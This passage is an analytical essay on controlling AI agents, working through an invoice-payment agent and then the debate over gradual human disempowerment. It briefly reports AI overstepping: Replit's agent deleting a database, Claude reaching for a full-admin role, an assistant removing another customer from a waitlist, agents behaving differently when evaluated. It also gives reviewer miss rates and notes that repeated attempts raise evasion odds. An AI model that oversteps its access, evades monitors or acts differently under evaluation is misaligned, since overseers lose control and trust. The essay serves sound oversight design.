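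The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint advice from six cybersecurity agencies in five countries, is stricter. It says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this might rule out an agent that pays invoices. A company could argue that small payments to known suppliers are low-risk, but that is true only if something other than the agent's judgment limits the amounts and the recipients.

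### Narrow access that expires

Suppose the company receives 600 invoices a day, worth $1,000 each on average, and wants an AI agent to pay them. Least privilege is the security rule that a person or program gets only the access its task requires. Under this rule, the agent can read invoices, orders and delivery notes, and can pay suppliers the company already uses. It cannot add a supplier, change bank details or write emails in the company's name. The bank accepts its payments only to accounts on an approved list, up to $20,000 per payment and $800,000 per day.

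The most the company can then lose is roughly the daily limit times the number of days before somebody notices. That is still a lot of money, because the limit has to be higher than the $600,000 the company pays on a normal day. The approved list protects the company more, because a payment to the wrong supplier on the list at least goes to a business the company knows and can ask for a refund.

The bank has to enforce these limits, since an instruction alone did not stop Replit's agent from deleting a database. Agents can also ask for more access than they need. Anthropic reports that when one of its employees asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and an automated reviewer stopped it.

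Least privilege takes effort, because someone has to work out what the agent needs, and a genuine invoice for $25,000 now has to wait for a person. Each delay is a reason to widen the agent's access a little. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical organisation that avoids this work and delay by giving a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it installs the agent. An outsider then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits all its access, and can change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything.

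Setting authority to expire ends permissions that somebody granted for a good reason and then forgot. The company might let the agent pay invoices for three months and renew the permission only after reviewing its errors and how it used its access. The same applies to the digital keys an agent uses to log in to other systems. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the institute's specialists, warns that anyone who obtains some common kinds of key can use them, and that people often leave keys unprotected in ordinary files. If a key leaks at a random moment, a thief can use it for an average of six months if the company replaces it every year, or 30 minutes if it lasts an hour.

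Expiry dates do little against a fast attack, which can be over before even a short-lived key expires. They can also cause failures, since a permission that lapses on the day rent is due will stop the payment. A manager who renews 40 permissions every quarter may develop the same approval fatigue as a clerk. The agencies also advise that agents should not be able to change their own privileges. Otherwise, an agent could keep renewing its own authority past the expiry date.

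### Dividing the work

Separation of duties prevents any person or program from completing a sensitive action alone. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests giving agents distinct roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". To keep instructions hidden in an invoice from reaching an agent that can make payments, the company could have one agent read each invoice and pass on only the supplier's number, the order number and the amount. A second agent, which never sees the invoice, checks these details against the company's records and makes the payment.

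Responsibilities should also be divided among employees. If one employee can add a supplier, confirm a delivery and set the agent's payment limits, that employee can steal without deceiving the agent. The company could let the purchasing department propose a new supplier and have someone in another department confirm the bank details by calling a phone number already on file.

Dividing work among agents helps less when they share a weakness. Two copies of one model may misread the same order in the same way. A shared login also weakens the separation between two agents, because neither the bank nor an auditor can tell which of them acted. NIST reports that people commonly share their own passwords with agents, which creates the same problem, and recommends that every agent have its own identity linked to the person or system that operates it.

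More handovers between agents can also make responsibility harder to trace. If one agent plans a payment, another retrieves the order and a third pays, it may be unclear afterwards which of them caused an error. The joint guidance treats this as a separate risk.

### Two signatures for what nobody can undo

Human approval is most useful for irreversible actions that would do great harm if wrong. The company might require two people to approve any payment above $20,000 and any change to a supplier's bank details. If 1 per cent of its 600 daily invoices are that large, both people would review six payments a day. At ten minutes per payment, this would take two hours of staff time in total. Having just one person check each of the 600 invoices with the same care would take 100 hours of staff time a day.

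A second signature adds less protection than it seems to if neither signer checks carefully. Working independently, two people who each catch 13.6 per cent of errors, like the testers in Anthropic's trial with planted commands, would together catch about 25 per cent. If each caught 80 per cent, they would together catch 96 per cent. In practice, the second person often checks less carefully after seeing the first signature, so both should examine the invoice and the bank details before either learns the other's decision.

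Official advice differs on how much to rely on human approval. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and it could not undo the removal. The agency recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do, especially when their actions may affect other people. NIST warns against relying too heavily on approvals. It compares approval fatigue to the effect of an attack in which criminals flood someone with login requests until the person accepts one.

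The two warnings are compatible if human approvals are rare and limited to important actions. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and also requiring human approval only when the stakes are high. It says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is needed. An agent that made this decision itself would be least likely to ask for approval of risky payments it had mistaken for safe ones.

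### Buying time to reverse a mistake

A bank transfer is hard to recall, but a company can delay sending it to leave time to cancel. If an AI agent schedules each payment three days ahead, and staff have a 40 per cent chance of noticing a wrong one on each of those days, they will catch about 78 per cent of wrong payments before the money leaves. Most suppliers give 30 days to pay, so the delay does little harm. The same delay would make an agent useless for trading shares or shutting a valve.

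Delaying a payment helps only if someone checks it during the delay. A delay therefore works best when combined with something that prompts a check, such as a message telling the supplier what the company is about to pay. A supplier who expects $4,000 and reads that the payment will be $40 will usually phone the company.

Rollback means restoring an earlier state. If the company keeps daily copies of its supplier list, it can restore yesterday's bank details after a faulty update. The joint guidance also recommends keeping earlier versions of the agent itself, so that an organisation can return to one that behaved well. This would help if a vendor's update doubled the error rate. But restoring the software does not bring back a payment, and confidential information cannot be recalled once an outsider has a copy. For those actions, the company has to rely on limits that apply before the agent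 acts.

### Records, planted errors and a fallback

All of these measures work better if the company finds out quickly when something has gone wrong. It should not have to rely on the agent's account of what it did, so it needs an independent record that the agent can neither write nor delete. For example, the company can compare the bank's list of payments every morning with the payments the agent reports. The Australian Signals Directorate advises running agents in environments without write access to logs, and having a person review any request to delete a log before it is carried out.

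Keeping a record of an AI system's actions does not prevent harm by itself. Records also get long and repetitive, so auditors may struggle to find the few lines that matter. A company that never reads its records will use them only after a disaster. Comparing two totals every day would often be more useful than keeping a complete archive.

Planting errors is a way to test whether the other measures work. The company could mix 50 false invoices in with the real ones over a few months, all payable to one of its own accounts so that no money is lost if one gets through. If its checks catch 40, they probably catch between 67 and 89 per cent of errors of that kind.

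The test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought of planting. It may also be misleading if the false invoices are easy to recognise, since the joint guidance warns that agents may change their behaviour when under evaluation, as people do. Staff may resent being tested, particularly if their manager uses the results to punish them rather than to reduce the number of approvals they handle.

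With a working fallback, the company can switch the agent off and still pay its bills. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, and covers industrial systems such as power plants. It says that any process using AI should be able to revert to manual control or conventional automation, and recommends deciding in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before operators stop using it. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

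For the invoice company, conventional automation might be a simple program that pays rent, electricity and wages on fixed dates. Clerks could handle the most urgent remaining invoices if they still practise the work. A company that can manage for a week without its agent can also switch it off at the first sign of trouble and investigate afterwards, whereas Knight Capital kept trading while its staff searched for the fault. NIST adds that an organisation should check and strengthen its containment before it lets the agents resume.

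### What the measures cost and what they miss

Together these measures could cost more than the agent saves. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the overhead of monitoring an AI on high-consequence work may make a human the cheaper choice. If the agent saves $300,000 a year in clerks' time and safe operation costs $350,000, the company should keep the clerks. The Australian Signals Directorate also suggests considering whether simpler software could do the job, or whether the organisation could drop the process. For example, a company that receives 30 invoices a month from the same cleaning firm could ask for a single monthly invoice instead.

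Most limits on an agent also do nothing about a harmful rule that its owners have authorised. Robodebt needed access to income records and the power to raise debts, so least privilege would have allowed both. An expiry date on its authority might have forced a review, and an independent record could have shown how many debts were wrong. But the departments' leaders could have renewed the authority and ignored the record. Protection against an institution's own leaders has to come from a body they do not control, such as a court.

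### Machines that check machines

An automated reviewer is attractive because boredom doesn't affect its work. In Anthropic's trial with planted commands, it performed as well late in a session as at the start. It can also examine every action, which no company could afford to have a careful person do.

It still makes errors of two kinds, and reducing one tends to increase the other. Anthropic's figures from March 2026 compare its reviewer's quick filter, which errs on the side of blocking, with the full two-step process:

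| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter followed by slower review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose an agent takes a million actions that reach the reviewer, and 100 of them are overeager. At these rates, the filter alone would let through about seven of the 100 but block about 85,000 harmless actions. With the slower review, about 17 overeager actions would get through, and only 4,000 harmless ones would be blocked. Anthropic chose to include the slower review, which is understandable because users would probably switch off a reviewer that needlessly blocked 85,000 actions. A bank that handles very large transfers might choose the filter alone.

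The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Later in 2026 Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the reviewer with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Part of that improvement came on attacks that Apollo had shown to Anthropic. But the improvement seems real, because on a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the stronger reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. However, the 7 per cent rate is for deliberate attacks and the 17 per cent rate is for overeager actions, so the lower figure does not show that the reviewer improved between March and August.

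Repeated attempts also increase the chance of getting past the reviewer. If each attempt had an independent 7 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 52 per cent chance of at least one success. Anthropic's system returns control to the user after three blocks in a row, which would reduce the chance to about 20 per cent. Limiting the number of attempts can therefore improve safety as much as using a better reviewer.

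In another test, the outside evaluator Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts using 72 scenarios against three of Anthropic's newest models with the reviewer on, and none succeeded. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time without the reviewer, so the test mostly shows that the models themselves resisted these attacks and could hardly have shown what the reviewer added.

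Someone also has to check the AI reviewer's decisions. A second AI reviewer would help if it made different errors. Two reviewers that each miss 17 per cent would together miss about 3 per cent if their errors were independent, but still 17 per cent if they always missed the same things. In March, Anthropic's reviewer used one Claude model to judge the actions of another, so some shared blind spots are likely. Adding more reviewers from the same vendor would not remove them.

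The chain of checkers has to end in a check that does not require the same kind of judgment. A bank's payment limit is one example, because applying it requires no opinion about whether a payment is sensible. Testing a checker with planted errors is another, because the company already knows the right answers. NIST includes validating and securing the monitors among its ten key practices, and so treats them as systems that can also fail.

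Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, although the testers in its trial did poorly. Those testers faced a stream of routine requests, whereas the advice concerns a small number of changes that the reviewer knows are important. People probably do better under those conditions, but the trial did not test them.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's 2024 AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help decide who receives public benefits. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the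 system safely. The article also names automation bias as something overseers should remain aware of.

Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

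Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every decision, so it can be enough for someone to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. It also sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A company could train its overseers, warn them about automation bias and install a stop button, and the overseers could still miss almost every error. Testing them with planted errors would reveal this, but the article does not mention such tests.

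An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An ordinary invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk. A scheme like Robodebt might also fall outside the duties because, according to the Act's preamble, the definition of AI should not cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

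The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, whether by AI or simple arithmetic, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

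The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since an organisation could have a clerk sign each decision. European data protection authorities partly closed it in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a harder case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people could have been left without an explanation, because the lender often cannot explain the score and the agency would not have had to. In Aghion and Tirole's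 terms, the court gave more weight to real authority than to formal authority.

The ruling leaves open how strong the influence has to be. A lender that follows the score in 99 per cent of cases is presumably covered, but one that follows it in 80 per cent might not be. The law can also reduce accuracy, since people who overrule a good algorithm often make its results worse. The best defence of Article 22 is that it lets the person affected supply facts missing from the file. Under such a rule, a woman with a Robodebt notice could have shown someone her payslips.

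### When oversight protects the system

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and government, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies from around the world. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. He also argues that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

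The second criticism, that the promise of human oversight can lead to the use of worse systems, matters more because it would apply even if training improved the overseers somewhat. Suppose a city wants to use software that wrongly flags one family in ten for a child welfare investigation. The council might reject the software if no human reviewed its decisions, but approve it with a reviewer on the assumption that the reviewer will catch the errors, although nobody has tested whether reviewers do.

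Green proposes moving the burden to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting one, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that Green's evidence shows how badly people perform under poor conditions. Some overseers do well, such as the minority of bail judges who beat the algorithm, and feedback appears to help. Overseers can also be useful without catching many individual errors. The long-serving employee who told a journalist about Robodebt's false debts could not stop them but helped make them public. Institutions fail too. Ministers approved Robodebt after officials had misled the Cabinet, which shows that a review before adoption depends on reviewers receiving accurate information.

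These replies explain why a government might keep human overseers, but they don't answer the objection that untested oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. Requiring evidence in advance that the oversight works, as Green demands, answers that objection and still allows a government to keep the overseers. Before anyone votes on the system, an agency could test the proposed oversight with planted errors for a few months and publish the percentage caught.

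Overseers can also be blamed when an automated system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Accounts of both emphasised operators' errors, although the design of the automation had helped to confuse the operators.

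In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame because she had been looking away from the road. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself, a task that Bainbridge had described decades earlier as close to impossible.

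Operators should sometimes be liable. People who face no consequences have less reason to pay attention, and an operator who ignores a clear warning with plenty of time to act deserves some of the blame. Responsibility should depend on what the operator could have done, given how much time and information they had and whether they could refuse without being punished.

The Australian Signals Directorate sensibly recommends clearly assigning responsibility for an agent's errors, but this advice does not settle who should be responsible. The invoice company could assign responsibility to the clerk. But if the clerk has to approve 600 payments in an eight-hour day, each one gets 48 seconds, and the manager who set that workload has more control than the clerk over what the clerk misses.

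## Whether many separate handovers add up to a permanent loss of control

Delegation is less voluntary when rivals delegate too. A manager may feel forced to give a clerk only 48 seconds to check each payment because a competitor has stopped checking payments altogether. If every company and government feels this pressure, handovers that each seem sensible could together leave people with less control than any of these organizations wanted.

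### When rivals delegate too

Suppose two lenders compete for the same borrowers. Both use AI to assess applications, and both have employees review every decision, which takes two days. Each lender makes $5 million a year. A lender that drops the review saves $500,000 in wages but loses $1.5 million on bad loans that its reviewers would have stopped, so it is $1 million worse off. But it can now answer applicants within minutes. If its rival still takes two days, the faster lender wins customers worth $2 million a year from it. One lender's annual profit then depends on both lenders' choices:

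| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Lender keeps review | $5 million | $3 million |
| Lender drops review | $6 million | $4 million |

A lender earns $1 million more by dropping the review, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it voluntarily and earn $4 million each, although they would have earned $5 million each if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If a lender needs $3.5 million a year to stay in business, one that keeps the review when its rival doesn't will go bankrupt, and only lenders without human review will remain.

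A fine of more than $1 million for dropping the review would solve the problem, and both lenders would have reason to support it. They would have less reason if other people bore the cost of the errors. For example, if the errors were wrongful rejections that cost applicants $1.5 million and the lenders nothing, each lender would save $500,000 even if both dropped the review, and they might lobby together against the fine. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that an AI developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while the benefit goes to everyone.

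The lenders might also keep their reviews without a fine, because they compete year after year. Suppose each keeps its review as long as the other does, and drops it for good if the other stops. A lender that stops first gains $1 million in the first year and loses $1 million in every later year, so cheating doesn't pay if they expect to compete for more than one further year. But this only works if each lender can see what the other is doing. A lender could keep its reviewers and give them 48 seconds per application, which would look much like a real review from outside. If the rival took five years to notice, the cheat would gain $5 million before losing anything.

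Competition that pushes lenders to drop human review does no harm when the review was useless. People who can overrule a more accurate machine often make its results worse, and in such cases lenders and borrowers may both gain from dropping the review. But a lender under competitive pressure has the same reason to drop a useful check as a useless one.

### Six claims about society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this kind of reasoning to society as a whole. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans could permanently lose influence through many small replacements by AI, without any takeover. The argument consists of six claims:

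1. Large systems such as economies and governments mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
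4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. For example, a company can use its wealth to change the law, and then use the new law to become wealthier.
6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

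Most of the argument depends on the idea that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work. A government that mistreats its people still needs them to grow food, staff its offices and fight its wars, which limits how badly it can treat them and for how long. Kulveit and colleagues say this dependence is easy to overlook "because we have never seen its absence". The idea is also hard to test, because no society has ever run without human work.

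The historical evidence is mixed on whether depending on people's work stops governments from mistreating them. As the paper acknowledges, governments that depended entirely on human work have still seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. This dependence has protected people from some abuses, but it has never guaranteed decent treatment.

### The economy, the state and culture

The evidence is strongest for how the economy has worked up to now. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures showing that consumer spending is about 70 per cent of US GDP, and that workers' share of GDP stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and customers can afford it mostly because they earn wages themselves.

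Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly all mental work, leaving few jobs to move to. They give several reasons why employers would switch quickly. A human expert needs years of training, while a company can copy a program as often as it can pay for the computers to run it. Employers also pay social security contributions for clerks but not for software. And people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take over, so skills disappear faster and employers come to need the machines.

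People could lose influence in this way while getting richer. Suppose their total income rises from 100 units to 200, while the whole economy grows from 100 units to 10,000 and AI-run businesses spend the rest on more computers. People then account for 2 per cent of spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and warn that it could look like prosperity. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs. If they used to spend 50 units on food, land and energy, and AI-run businesses bid those prices up fivefold, the same goods would cost 250 units, more than their income of 200.

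This last part is conjecture. Companies already compete with households for land and electricity, but those companies have human owners. The example holds only if AI systems control most spending and direct it to purposes no human chose.

The argument about the state is that a government funded by taxes on wages needs citizens who are able and willing to work, while one funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care whether its citizens were represented. AI might also give the government more influence over what citizens think and do, making it harder for them to organise. Politicians could come to rely on AI to propose laws, draft them and explain existing law.

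Governments clearly depend on taxpayers today, but the claim that they would neglect people who no longer paid taxes is an inference from incentives. Governments also respond to constitutions, elections and officials' sense of duty. Countries that rely on oil revenue are a rough comparison, and they range from Norway's democracy to absolute monarchies.

Culture matters because people's beliefs about AI affect how much they hand over to it. In the past, a group whose ideology told its members to stop working or to die would not have lasted long. If machines did the work, a society with ideas that harmed its own people could last much longer. AI could also come to produce most of what people read and watch, and provide much of their companionship. AI can produce a great deal of culture, but it is conjecture that this would persuade people to give up control.

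Companies that profit from replacing workers would have the money and the motive to influence laws and public opinion. This is easy to believe, since companies already lobby and advertise, but the strength of the effect is unknown, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate it. They conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

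### Davidson's reply

The researcher Tom Davidson responded to the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he described as very rough. He liked much of the paper, including its point about culture. His main objection was that the versions of its argument he found convincing either require misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not do what people want, or end with a few people holding power. He did not think they showed how all humans could lose power.

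On the economy, Davidson agrees that people would stop earning wages. But some people would still own the companies, land and computers, and could have AI invest for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to those owners. If they do earn wages, Davidson expects competition to keep them low, because anyone can keep copying an AI until each copy earns barely enough to pay for its computer. If AI systems earned more than that, governments could tax the income and give the revenue to people.

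Suppose a town of 100 people has an income of 100 units. Wages, which everyone shares equally, make up 60 units, and capital income makes up the other 40. Half the residents own no capital, so together they receive 30 units. If AI takes over all the work and all income becomes capital income, the residents as a group still receive everything the town earns, but the half without capital receive nothing, however fast the economy grows. Davidson accepts that his argument points to this kind of concentration. He suggests that governments could give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns, so that their income would not depend on new state payments each year.

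On culture, Davidson replies that people with money would still decide what sells. Some would fall for addictive or manipulative content, but they would visibly do badly, and others would copy people who were doing well.

Davidson finds it hard to see how the people at the top of the state would lose power. A few countries and companies lead in AI, so only a small number of people would have to agree to hold back. They would deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers could warn them where their rivalry was heading. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

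He also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and more capable and better-motivated AI might get people more of what they want. He thinks it could be "a grave mistake not to hand over control" if there were strong evidence that an AI was deeply aligned. This is the accuracy argument for delegation applied to government. The argument is strong if the evidence of alignment is as good as Davidson requires, but people would have to judge that evidence before giving up the power to reverse their decision.

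Davidson would also leave most work on the problem until later, because people could watch a gradual process unfold and respond with the help of better AI. A coup or a rebellion, by contrast, might become obvious only when it was too late to stop. He doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AI systems could work on alignment for years during the process. They would either make good progress or be so misaligned that the real danger was rebellion.

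Davidson then tried to make the best case for the other side. His scenario has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and customers who prefer AI that flatters them. People come to believe AI systems deserve to pursue their own projects, and they dismiss warnings as attacks on their way of life. Rival governments cannot make a deal because none will let another's AI inspect its systems. In the end, people have to use AI that gives them a tiny benefit and diverts more than 99 per cent of the resources to its own ends. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely.

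### What "aligned" means, and who could coordinate

Much of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit wrote that gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI did what its developer wanted and resolved conflicts between the developer's wishes tolerably well. Kulveit agreed that the argument fails if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Davidson replied that even the weaker kind of alignment would make him much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

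Kulveit expects a government's AI to be aligned with the institution rather than the people nominally in charge of it. His example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, whose predecessors go back to about the thirteenth century. At that time, the king had a large say in customs duties and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he now has almost no say. If AI served the state in the same way, Kulveit thinks officials would merely approve what it did. If it served a particular president instead, the country would be moving towards a personal dictatorship.

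The distinction between formal and real authority is sound, but the historical example fits poorly. Another commenter pointed out that English kings did not lose their power smoothly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he tried to defy Parliament. This looks more like a violent takeover followed by prudent surrenders of power. The king's power also passed to other people, so the example shows how one person can become a figurehead but not how everyone can.

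Kulveit also objected that income from capital is only as safe as the state that protects property. Davidson answered that people already depend on the state for this. A commenter replying on Kulveit's behalf said the dependence would be different, because someone who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might. The same commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Someone else responded that these legal limits would restrict AI systems at least as much as people, and so would favour the humans who were allowed to invest.

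Another of the paper's authors argued that leaders could fail to coordinate even if they understood the danger. A leader might accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. Others would then have to accept similar deals to keep up, even if they cared about the longer term. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to share the gains, and there may be no obviously fair split.

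The same author worried most that safe AI might perform much worse than unsafe AI, in which case developers might not use aligned systems even if they knew how to build them. The lenders' table also applies here, with "safe but slower AI" in place of human review. Davidson conceded that competition could push people to hand control to misaligned AI, but he still thought people could probably regain control from systems that were not seeking power.

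Davidson has the stronger argument on whether all humans would lose power, because the paper does not explain in enough detail how owners and heads of government would lose control of AI that does what they ask. The two sides are much closer on whether most humans could lose power than their argument suggests. Someone who has no capital, and whose government doesn't need them, gains little from a few dozen other people still being in charge.

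### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three.

Experts estimated the harm from 24 risks over the next five years, each rating only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

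Delegation falls under loss of human agency and autonomy, one of the 24 risks, and 127 of the experts claimed expertise in that risk. It was not among the five risks with the highest expected severity. Assuming pragmatic efforts, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 5 per cent for every risk and above 10 per cent for only five. Loss of agency was not one of those five, so its average estimate was between 5 and 10 per cent.

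Experts were more worried about the concentration of power. They gave it an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changed and 11 per cent with pragmatic efforts. For competitive races between AI developers or states, their estimate fell from about 17 per cent to 7 per cent. The researchers caution that the largest falls may partly reflect high starting points, but the experts evidently thought people could do something about competitive pressure.

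These results seem to fit Davidson's ranking, in which concentrated power is more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. But they are weak evidence for it, because different groups of experts rated each risk, and five years is short for a process that might take decades. The researchers also note that their scale may suit sudden harms better than gradual social changes.

The category was broad. One expert who mentioned gradual disempowerment gave a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe without further efforts and 5 per cent with them. Another justified a 10 per cent chance of severe harm by pointing to suicides linked to emotional reliance on chatbots. An average of such estimates does not measure the chance that humanity loses control of its institutions.

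The percentages are also not backed by a record of accurate forecasting. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The study shows that many people who work on AI risk take the loss of agency seriously, but it cannot show whether they are right.

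### When a loss is permanent

Companies and governments often delegate decisions without permanently losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation and have no realistic way of regaining it. Neither dependence on machines nor a temporary loss of control, however long, meets this standard.

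People have meaningful influence if their institutions can still set important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. They do not need to supervise every action or understand every program. For example, a city council whose traffic lights run entirely on AI still has meaningful influence if it can replace the system. It may not have that influence if it can neither refuse changes to the lights nor find another supplier, even if the city's engineers approve every change.

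The analysis also separates the two conditions mathematically. Let *p* be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, *Q* the chance that humanity then avoids every permanent disaster, and *g* the chance of a permanent disaster without any such catastrophe. The total chance of a permanent disaster is

*p*(1 − *Q*) + *g*

If *p* is 2 per cent, *Q* is 90 per cent and *g* is 0.5 per cent, the first part comes to 0.2 per cent and the total to 0.7 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how someone who looked only at catastrophes could miss most of the risk. Gradual disempowerment belongs in *g* because it might happen without any single event that people would call a disaster.

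Decisions that are easy to reverse one at a time can be hard to reverse together. Suppose 100 companies each employ 20 clerks to process invoices. If ten companies switch to AI and one later wants to switch back, it can recruit from the 1,800 clerks who still do the work elsewhere. If 99 have switched, it would have to hire all 20 clerks at the last company. Each of the 99 may have been right that it could go back, as long as few others switched.

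Even then, the loss would not be permanent. The companies could train new clerks in a year or two if they were willing to pay. The loss would last only if something kept people from rebuilding their skills. Competition could do that, since a company that paid to retrain clerks might lose customers to competitors that did not. A law could remove that disadvantage by requiring every company to keep some trained staff.

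A permanent loss therefore requires people to lose the power to change the rules as well. This is why the argument about the state and culture matters so much to Kulveit and colleagues. Economic dependence on AI is a serious problem, but voters can correct it as long as they can still pass such a law and have it enforced. It may not get corrected if officials no longer need voters, or if voters no longer want the law. Kulveit and colleagues explain how this could happen, but their evidence does not show that it would be irreversible.

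### Signs that would tell the views apart

The most direct way to test whether handovers are permanent is to see whether institutions can take authority back from an AI system when they decide to. Some past reversals are encouraging. Ethereum's users undid the theft from The DAO, and the Australian government stopped Robodebt and repaid the money. But both cases involved simple software that had plainly gone wrong, and Australia took years to act. A harder test would be whether a hospital, bank or ministry could withdraw authority from an AI system that was working well while its rivals kept using theirs. Kulveit and colleagues' fear of a one-way process becomes less plausible if institutions regularly manage this, and more plausible if they try but have to give up because of cost, missing staff or lost customers.

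Davidson and Kulveit also differ on who could overrule the AI. On Davidson's account, heads of government and company owners should still be able to, even if nobody else can. Kulveit would expect the institution to continue on its course even when they reject the AI's advice. Researchers could test this by finding cases where a minister rejected an AI system's recommendation and checking what the ministry did a year later.

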